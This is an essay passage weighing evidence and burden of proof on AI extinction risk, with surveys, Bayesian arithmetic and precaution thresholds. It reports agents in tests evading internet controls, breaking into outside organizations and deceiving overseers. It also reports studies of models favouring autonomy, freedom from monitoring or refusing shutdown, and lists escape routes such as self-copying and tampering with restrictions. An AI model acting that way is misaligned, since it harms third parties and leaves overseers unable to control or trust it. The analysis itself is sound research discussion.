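Faulty set-ups therefore don't explain everything the agents did, and they explain how only some of the agents got the opportunity to do it. In the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test at OpenAI, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. AISI had left the internet connected on purpose.

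Newport's point about missing refusals also applies to only part of the evidence. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, but the Claude models in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July still had their safety training. They lacked only the separate filters and monitoring that come with the public versions. Such protections do make a large difference. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

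None of this is evidence that an agent wanted power for its own sake or had a long-term plan for it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and AISI's agents didn't attack the institute's own systems. When Mythos 5 needed something that cost money, it tried and failed to get the money, then found a free alternative and stopped looking for money. An instrumental convergence theorist would expect the agent to look for money, and Thorstad would expect it to stop once it no longer needed any. Of his three claims, the incidents give some support to the second, that agents are likely to pursue power, at least in the modest sense of access to other people's computers. They give almost no support to the third, that agents would pursue power until humanity had lost control.

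It is hard to tell how common this behaviour is. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. Many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking and gave the model little chance to attack anybody, so the rate of seven bad runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is not a useful estimate. The search may also have missed cases. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious, and Anthropic's first search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. METR (2026) made a first scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside.

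### Do models pursue goals coherently?

The incidents were accidents, so nobody chose the conditions or decided beforehand what to measure. Several research groups have studied more directly whether language models pursue goals consistently.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities when given a goal. A weak model can use all of its ability and still perform worse than a strong model that uses only part of its own. In one kind of task, the model had to build a tower from blocks whose heights it could measure only imprecisely. The researchers first tested the component skills separately, such as measuring a block, and worked out how well a model with those skills should do at the whole task. Suppose random building gives a tower of 20 centimetres, the model's skills would allow 30, and it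 builds one of 27. It has then achieved 7 of the 10 centimetres its skills could add over random building, or 70%.

Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of 100%. A model might be able to measure a block several times and average the results, yet not do so when it was building. Encouraging it in the instructions helped only moderately. In early 2025 that was reassuring for anyone worried about relentless machines, but it no longer is, because the agents in OpenAI's test put in far more effort than the task was worth.

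Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences have the consistency that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing on a list of 500, and then tried to give each outcome a number that would predict the answers. The numbers predicted larger models' answers better. Circular preferences, which a money pump exploits, were rarer in larger models and occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest. The numbers also revealed some preferences that no developer would have wanted, such as valuing lives in some countries more than in others.

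This is evidence for Grace's claim that something pushes AI systems towards coherence, and against the view that language models have no stable preferences at all. But the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. Someone with no preference between Thornley's Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also name one if forced to, perhaps the egg half the time, and the researchers would record the two as equally good. To find a preferential gap, they would have to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the answers shifted.

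An agent's answers to questions about outcomes are also a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical but later found reasons to engage in it while running a business in a test.

Alexander Hägele and colleagues (January 2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures. A model that fails could be steadily pursuing the wrong thing, or it could be making a different mess each time. To separate the two, they gave models the same task repeatedly and split the error into two parts:

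error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Incoherence here is measured as the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has only bias, while one whose readings vary but are right on average has only variance.

The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. If they are right, the paperclip maximizer is a misleading example of how AI would fail.

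However, the incoherent share of a model's error can rise as the model becomes less harmful, as Anthropic's later experiments illustrate. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. If a harmful run counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, with 0 as the right result, then Mythos 5 has a bias² of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The variance is the incoherent part, so it makes up a fifth of the total error. For the newer models, bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.21, so the incoherent share is 70%.

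By this measure the newer models fail mostly at random, but the measure reflects only how often they fail, because with results of 0 and 1 the random share always equals one minus the failure rate. In any failed run, the agent may have followed a careful plan throughout. A person who commits one elaborate fraud in an otherwise honest career would also score as highly incoherent. Hägele and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that all copies of a model will share one hidden goal and pursue it every time. It is a weaker reason to expect any particular failure to be clumsy, and the agent that AISI caught made a sustained effort to deceive people.

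### Training a model to be good

Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things more than money. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tried giving AI agents a similar character on a small scale, and argue in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* that doing so could backfire.

The researchers trained versions of three publicly available models, ranging from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each version learned from one of three sets of principles, called constitutions. The "virtuous" constitution follows Aristotle's ethics and includes honesty, justice and temperance, as well as autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence. The "subordinate" one is based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves and requires the model to accept goals that humans set for it. The third is a generic mixture of principles for being helpful and harmless.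 In each case, a model used the constitution to criticize and rewrite answers to awkward requests, and the researchers trained on the rewritten answers.

They then tested two kinds of safety. The first tests checked whether the model would help a user do harm, for instance by making a weapon or spreading misinformation. The second checked whether it would endorse or display tendencies that could be dangerous in a vastly more powerful system, such as wanting more resources or freedom from constant monitoring. The virtuous models did especially well on the first tests, but the more of this training they received, the worse they did on the second. The subordinate models were the least inclined to resist human control but the most willing to help people do harm.

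The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. A constitution that praises autonomy will naturally produce a model that praises autonomy, and wanting a justification before someone changes your values is very different from killing everyone. Many people want more skills and less supervision without being dangerous. Del Pinal and colleagues say these traits would be an existential risk only in a super-capable system, but the dispute is about whether they would be one even then.

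Still, the experiment points to a problem with relying on good values alone. A decent agent that is sure it knows best may have a reason to refuse shutdown, even without a goal like maximizing paperclips. An obedient agent avoids that problem but is only as safe as the person giving the orders. Thorstad's dog, which drops things on request, would presumably also obey someone with bad intentions.

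### Losing control, and getting it back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio and published in February 2026, is the broadest expert assessment of these risks. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

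The companies disclosed their incidents months later, so the contributors couldn't take them into account. By the contributors' definition, none of the incidents was a loss of control, because people regained it. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing. But discovery was often slow. A team at OpenAI noticed warning signs in late May. The company's agents had resumed their unauthorized activity by July 8, and the alert that led to their being stopped came on July 19. Anthropic didn't find an incident from January until August. The two affected organizations that it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

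OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and thinks today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. That goes further than the experts went in February, though the company may mean something less permanent by "loss of control" than they did. The summer's events showed that agents can work against their operators' wishes for days before anyone steps in, even at organizations that employ leading AI safety specialists.

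This evidence bears mainly on the third premise of Carlsmith's argument, that building useful agents that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will. Anthropic's testing before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. If someone therefore raises the probability of that premise from Carlsmith's 40% to 60% and keeps his other 2021 figures, their overall probability should rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, and these incidents caused far less.

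They are even weaker evidence about whether agents could permanently take power from nearly all of humanity, or would then let everyone die. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test has shown that it will do something its makers didn't want. It hasn't had to run a power station, find the inhabitants of a remote island or defend itself against governments that know about it. AISI's agents couldn't continue after staff terminated their runs.

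## In the argument over extinction, who has to prove what?

Most of the path to extinction remains untested after the incidents of 2026, so much of the public argument is about who has to supply the missing evidence. The usual answer is that whoever makes the claim has to supply it.

How much evidence is enough depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. If a man tells his neighbour that there was a fox in her garden last night, she will probably believe him. If he says it was a tiger, she will want a photograph. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, shows why she is right:

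odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose the man is 100 times as likely to report an animal that was there as one that wasn't. If foxes visit the garden one night in ten, his report of a fox raises the odds that one was there from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%. If the chance of a tiger was one in a million, his report of a tiger raises it only to about one in 10,000.

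In this sense, extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But the neighbour knows roughly how often foxes come, and she could look up how often tigers escape. Nobody has records like these for machines that could take over the world, so people disagree about how likely a takeover is before they consider the evidence, and therefore about how much evidence to ask for.

### The teapot

Bertrand Russell imagined somebody claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could prove this false, but that is no reason to believe it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has compared the threat of extinction by AI to Russell's teapot. If the comparison holds, the burden of proof falls on the people who warn of extinction, and LeCun doesn't have to prove that superintelligence won't kill everyone.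 The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a related complaint in a 2023 essay, asking what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence at an earlier step in the argument. Many arguments for extinction assume that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Thorstad, quoted in the literature review *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), calls this an extraordinary claim and points to obstacles such as the difficulty of making transistors smaller. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing rapidly, which is some evidence against him, though an agent that does 27 hours of skilled work is nowhere near as far ahead of people as people are of mice.

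Marcus demands that somebody explain how hostile machines would actually kill everyone. This is a fair thing to ask, but critics can object to an answer with or without details. Every added detail is one more thing that has to happen, so a detailed scenario like *AI 2027* is very unlikely to come true as written, and critics can attack the details one by one. If the details are left out, critics can say that there is no mechanism. A more reasonable demand would be for one route to extinction that the relevant experts can't rule out at any step, without asking anybody to predict that events will follow it. The RAND study went some way towards meeting that demand.

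Russell's teapot is a good answer to anyone who argues that AI must be dangerous because nobody has proved it safe, but a weaker answer to people who give reasons for thinking it dangerous. The teapot is absurd partly because nobody has the means or a motive to put one in orbit. If several of the world's richest companies were racing to launch objects into the same orbit, and had already lost control of a few, a sensible astronomer would take the teapot more seriously. LeCun could still say that building strong agents is a long way from killing everyone, just as launching other objects is a long way from putting a teapot in orbit.

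He also makes a claim of his own. Grey and Segerie list his estimate of the chance of doom as below 0.01%. He wouldn't have to prove anything if he only said he wasn't convinced, but by putting the chance that low he claims to know a good deal about machines that don't exist yet, and he needs grounds for that too.

Humanity's record of survival is the obvious reason to doubt predictions of extinction, but it is limited evidence about AI. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, which is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours. In all that time, though, people never had to deal with agents more capable than themselves. Survivors would also see the same unbroken record however dangerous their past had been. The failure of past prophecies of extinction is weak evidence for the same reason, since anyone alive to check them will find that they all failed.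 Failed forecasts of smaller disasters, such as the mass famines that some biologists expected in the 1970s, are better evidence that frightened experts can be wrong.

None of this makes the new danger likely. Because the danger is unprecedented, we have reason to distrust both the past record and confident predictions of doom.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask anyone who expects humanity to survive to say how. The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and they describe four ways in which that could happen:

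- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story has its own weakness. A technical plateau has to last despite the great deal of money and talent devoted to AI progress. It would also have to come early, because millions of human-level systems controlling the economy and weapons could be dangerous even without superintelligence. A ban needs worldwide agreement, though each country and company has an interest in more advanced AI. Alignment is in doubt because people and machines may compete for the same resources, and because people plan to keep the machines under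 control. Oversight depends on inspectors, laws and off switches, all of which sometimes fail.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If oversight had a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would have a 1% chance of failing within a decade and a 95% chance within 3,000 years. Better AI could help with monitoring, but they expect periods when new abilities develop faster than safety techniques.

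Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failing. The table gives some of the combinations that Cappelen and colleagues work through. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
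| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist gives each of the four stories an even chance of failing, and so expects all four to fail one time in 16. The strong optimist puts the risk at 0.01%, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate. To reach that figure in this model, a person has to give every story a 90% chance of succeeding, or be 99.99% sure of a single one. Cappelen and colleagues think the stories' weaknesses make that much confidence inappropriate, and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

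One time in 16 is right only if the safeguards fail independently, like four coin tosses. In reality one cause could defeat several of them. If AI progress turns out to be fast and cheap, science won't stop it, a ban will be easy to break, and developers will have less time to get the goals right or to build good monitoring. Suppose that there is an even chance of this, that each safeguard fails 90% of the time if it happens, and that each fails 10% of the time if it doesn't. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall. But the chance that all four fail is

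0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

or one in three instead of one in 16. The formula that Cappelen and colleagues use allows for this, because each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The person filling in the numbers has to remember it, though. In this example the last safeguard fails half the time overall, but 90% of the time when the other three have already failed.

Whether a confident optimist needs one highly reliable safeguard also depends on whether safeguards tend to fail together. Four independent safeguards that each work 68% of the time would leave only about a 1% chance of destruction, so several mediocre ones would be enough. If their failures are correlated, adding more helps much less, and the optimist has to be able to name one that will hold when the others don't.

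One safeguard can prevent another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because no city is destroyed, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

"AI Survival Stories" says that its approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics. The approach is useful because it makes sceptics reveal which story they rely on, when "it'll be fine" can hide a guess about physics or about world government. But the arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's chain of premises, since "the technical plateau fails" is another way of saying that people manage to build very powerful systems. Asking the optimist to defend each way of surviving, instead of asking the pessimist to defend each step towards catastrophe as Carlsmith does, doesn't change the probability.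 Thorstad would also object that the second premise treats destruction as the default outcome of powerful AI, which is the claim he wants someone to prove.

The 5% figure covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy over thousands of years, so it can't confirm Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that all humans will die within a decade.

In a published reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the model leaves out some of the danger. She would also count as an existential catastrophe a world in which people survive but live miserably, for instance because machines take most of the resources. Her larger objection draws on Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, which Vredenburgh calls aggregative. In the model, humanity is safe if any one of the stories comes true. But if the danger comes from ordinary AI spreading through banks, armies and governments until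 they are fragile, a technical plateau doesn't remove it, because the systems that cause the fragility already exist.

If, for the moderate optimist, AI that has stopped improving still has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in this slower way, the total risk rises from 6.25% to 8.75%. The technical plateau has a 50% chance of happening, so the slower route adds 2.5 percentage points.

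Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would frighten people into a ban in such cases. Before a financial crisis, banks that run short of cash can borrow from other banks, so small failures cause no alarm while the reserves of the whole system shrink. She proposes something like the stress tests that central banks have used since the 2008 crisis, though she says researchers still have to work out how to test a society's resilience to AI.

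### Can anyone test it beforehand?

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is hard to meet safely, because the direct test of whether a superintelligent agent would kill everyone is to build one. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should run that experiment without already being confident that the agent would not kill everyone. Less direct experiments often require building more powerful AI too, which adds to the risk, if there is one.

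The alternative is theory. Kovarik and colleagues consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They ask what a mathematical model would have to contain before we could learn anything from it about the usual argument for this hypothesis, and they leave open whether the hypothesis is true. For comparison, they imagine a debate about a rocket pointed straight at the Moon. If the worry is that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon is useless, however accurate it is in other ways.

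They arrive at five conditions:

1. The things people care about can't be simple built-in parts of the model. A game in which the AI has one button for "help" and another for "harm" assumes away the difficulty of saying what harm is.
2. The AI must be able to change or take apart almost anything in its surroundings, since the argument says that it will want the materials.
3. Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
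4. The AI must have some way round the restrictions on it, such as persuading others to act for it, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using a trick that its designers didn't know about.
5. Somebody must have at least tried to make the model resemble reality.

The small worlds in which Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about power already fail the third condition, because they contain no people who could die. A model that met every condition on the list would probably be too complicated for even excellent mathematicians to work out what the AI would do. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real. They leave open the possibility that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each separately.

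Researchers have begun to do that. They can test whether a trained agent obeys a request to shut down, and whether its good behaviour carries over to situations it hasn't met before. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 to test a claim about why the model had attacked real companies, and changed its view because of the results. So people who fear extinction can partly meet Andreessen's demand by saying which findings would lower their estimate of the risk. A method that reliably predicted what a new model would do in unfamiliar situations ought to lower it a lot.

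Waiting also tests some claims. If humanity is still here in 2031, the claim that AI *will* kill us all by 2030 was wrong. Our survival wouldn't refute the claim that AI *could* do so, or an estimate of 10%, which implies a 90% chance that we survive. By Bayes' rule, it would raise the odds that a sceptic who put the risk at zero was right, rather than someone who put it at 10%, by a factor of only about 1.1.

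Researchers who can't easily test their conclusions need to be careful about their assumptions, and Bareis and colleagues found that much of the academic literature lacks this care. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research and narrowed the 233 results to 81 papers, each read by at least two team members. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support. Some defined dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or self-awareness and took for granted that AI would eventually develop them. One predicted that an AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality, and another simply assumed that human-level AI would pose an existential risk as soon as it existed. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on.

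This is a serious criticism of those papers. It applies less to the wider debate, much of which takes place in reports, books and blog posts that the databases don't cover. An argument about agents that pursue goals doesn't need to assume consciousness, so a paper that does assume it weakens its case unnecessarily. Bareis and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they call the predicted futures "wishful worries" instead of plausible ones. Finding that 81 papers support a claim badly is a good reason not to believe it on the strength of those papers, but calling the claim implausible is a separate claim that needs its own support.

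### What AI researchers say

If nobody can test the whole claim, expert opinion might stand in for proof. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, using nearly the same questions each time. The most recent survey, in 2024, had 1,580 participants. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the largest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It took place in October 2023 and included 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

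In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half gave 5% or more. The mean was 16.2%, because some gave much higher numbers. Two other randomly chosen groups answered narrower versions. One covered only the next 100 years and also had a median of 5%. The other covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the researchers' answers evidently depended on the wording.

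Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey and discusses it alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Other critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply, since only 15% of those invited did. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that she paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

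Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The result therefore can't be the work of committed worriers. But the 5% is less impressive as expert judgement, because people who had hardly considered the question gave about the same answer as people who had.

Small changes in how people are asked about extinction can greatly change their answers. Karger and colleagues (2023) told one group that the chance of being killed by lightning is one in 300,000, gave them other examples of rare events, and asked for answers in the form "one in X". This group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would more naturally write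 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but a method whose results can change this much is not very precise.

Answers also depend on who is asked. When organizers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

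A figure that points the other way became popular in April 2026, when *Nature* reported that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. It comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a University College London team. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team asked an open question about what worried researchers most. The 3% figure is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can see a one in 20 chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is certain and happening now. The interviews date from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Only 4% of those invited replied, according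 to AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. In either case, someone skilled at building AI systems may not have thought about what those systems might do to humanity.

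Individual estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. LeCun's figure is less than 0.01%, while Grey and Segerie list over 95% for Yudkowsky and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates often concern different outcomes, periods or conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano's 46%, also on Grey and Segerie's list, dates from 2023 and is the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people die in that period at 20%.

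Surveys show that some AI researchers take extinction seriously, contrary to what sceptics used to say. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though people can want that for reasons unrelated to extinction. Widespread worry among experts is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't establish whether a 5% chance of extinction is nearer the truth than 0.05% or 50%.

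### Moods with decimal points

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to others in three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nobody has such cases for superintelligence. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will affect society. The third is personal judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record.

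But a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the chances of very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. That result had a 37% chance if the estimates were right and a 90% chance if the true chances were ten times lower, so even 100 forecasts are barely enough to distinguish the two possibilities. For human extinction, there is no series of cases to score. In a tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, forecasters with excellent records put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

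Pinker is blunter and calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith had already admitted that his own figure depended partly on his mood.

Alexander defends giving numbers even when no formula produced them, because people have to talk about uncertain things somehow and words are vaguer. When Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, as Semafor reported, one reader could have taken that to mean 2% and another 40%. Numbers would have let them discover whether they disagreed. Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to reflect a lot of knowledge. A person should give heads a 50% chance whether they know that a coin is fair or know that it is biased but have no idea which way.

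Both positions are partly right, as the two coins show. Before any flips, both people should say 50%. After ten heads in a row, the one who knows the coin is fair should still say 50%, while the other should strongly expect another head. Most estimates of extinction risk resemble the second person's 50%. They may honestly summarize what somebody believes, and others can use them to check whether those beliefs are consistent. But nobody can tell from the number alone how much evidence is behind it or how quickly it should change.

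Pinker refuses to give a number, but he calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", and nobody would use that word for something with a one in five chance of happening. If he means less than one in 1,000, he has made an estimate, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to that estimate too, because there is no set of past cases and no theory from which to derive a very low probability.

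Estimates of p(doom) therefore don't meet anyone's burden of proof. Alexander's figure shows what he thinks, but to change Pinker's mind he has to give his reasons for it, and those would be just as good or bad without the number.

### "Will", "could" and "cannot"

People who say that AI *will* cause extinction have the heaviest burden of proof. Yudkowsky puts the probability at over 95%. In the survival stories model, that would mean each of the four stories has only about a 1.3% chance of saving humanity if the earlier ones have failed. To support his figure, he has to show that nobody has a good plan for alignment today and also that science, law and oversight will all almost certainly fail.

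The claim that AI could kill everyone is much easier to support if "could" means only that nobody has ruled extinction out. The RAND study is enough to support that. But most people who give this warning mean that the chance is large enough to worry about. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is a claim of that kind, and it needs support for every step, including the last one, from humanity losing control to everyone dying.

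Anyone who claims that AI cannot cause human extinction has to identify at least one obstacle that would stop every system anyone might build. Finding gaps in Yudkowsky's argument, or in 81 academic papers, doesn't do this. The claim is well supported for today's agents, which still depend on people for power and repairs. Extending it to all future systems requires an obstacle that would remain even if robots could do that work.

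## How much proof of safety should be required before developers go ahead?

Nobody has proved either that AI agents will cause extinction or that they can't. Developers still have to decide whether to train the next model or wait for better evidence, and governments have to decide whether to let them train it.

It can make sense to take precautions against something that probably won't happen. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 5% chance that the brakes on a school coach will fail. She expects them to hold, but she keeps the coach in the garage because cancelling a trip does very little harm compared with a crash. How sure she has to be before she acts depends on how bad each mistake would be.

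International law has a version of this idea, the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle covers extinction by AI and obliges states to regulate. They compare the situation to the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said "the proof, we fear, will kill us" and small island states wanted action before the science was settled.

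Druzin and colleagues rely partly on general agreement that the risk from AI is not zero. That condition is too weak, since hardly any new technology has zero risk. They also cite the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which requires "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a better test, but it does not specify how plausible the risk has to be.

### A threshold for delay

Simple arithmetic gives one answer. Suppose that delaying more powerful AI would cost B lives, because cures and other benefits would arrive later, and that extinction would cost L lives. Let p be the probability of extinction without the delay, and let r be the fraction by which the delay would cut it. The delay then saves p × r × L lives on average, so it is worth its cost if

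p > B / (r × L)

If B is 8 million, L is 8 billion and r is 10%, the delay saves more lives on average than it loses when the probability of extinction is above 1%. Someone who puts that probability at 5% would expect the delay to lower it to 4.5%. Half a percentage point of 8 billion is 40 million lives, five times the 8 million lost by delaying.

Nobody knows the true values of B and r, and the threshold depends heavily on both:

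| Lives lost through delay | Delay cuts the risk by 1% | Delay cuts the risk by 10% | Delay cuts the risk by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 8 million | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 80 million | 100% | 10% | 2% |

With the original numbers, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, should favour delay. The forecasters with excellent records, who gave 0.38%, should oppose it. But if delay would cut the risk by only 1%, the median researcher should oppose it too, and if it would cut the risk by half, the forecasters should favour it. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about delay because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts.

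About 60 million people die each year. A year's delay would lead to 8 million more deaths if the postponed AI would have prevented about 13% of those deaths, which is a lot to expect of any technology in a single year. Estimating r is even harder, because r depends on what people do with the extra time. The risk might fall by half if researchers used the year to find a reliable way of checking an agent's goals, but it might rise if one company stopped and less careful rivals overtook it. Suppose the delay is equally likely to cut the risk by 20% or raise it by 10%. The average cut is then 5%, and the threshold is 2%.

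The formula counts only deaths among people alive today. Including future generations, or the permanent disempowerment of survivors, would lower the threshold, while including benefits of AI other than saved lives would raise it. A delay that was worthwhile in its first year may also no longer be worthwhile in its tenth, because researchers may have run out of useful work to do by then.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

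Scientists have faced a decision like this before. In 1942, while American physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether its heat could start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen. If each reaction set off more, fusion could spread around the world.

Hans Bethe soon calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument more fully in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it. The report made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei would fuse, then compared the energy released with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. The losses were always larger, so the fire would go out. Even so, the three physicists called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex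 and lacked a good experimental basis.

Writers on AI risk often cite a threshold from this episode. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, is supposed to have decided to stop if the chance of disaster was above three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave no number and wrote that the physicists had needed a firm conclusion that the air and the sea could not explode. Bethe later insisted that they had found the disaster impossible, in which case there was no probability to compare with a threshold. So it is unclear whether anyone used the figure during the war, or whether Buck misunderstood Compton.

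A threshold of three in a million would have been very strict. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who adopts this threshold must be counting future generations, or think that risking everybody's life at once is worse than the expected number of deaths alone would make it. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is more than 30,000 times as high as that threshold.

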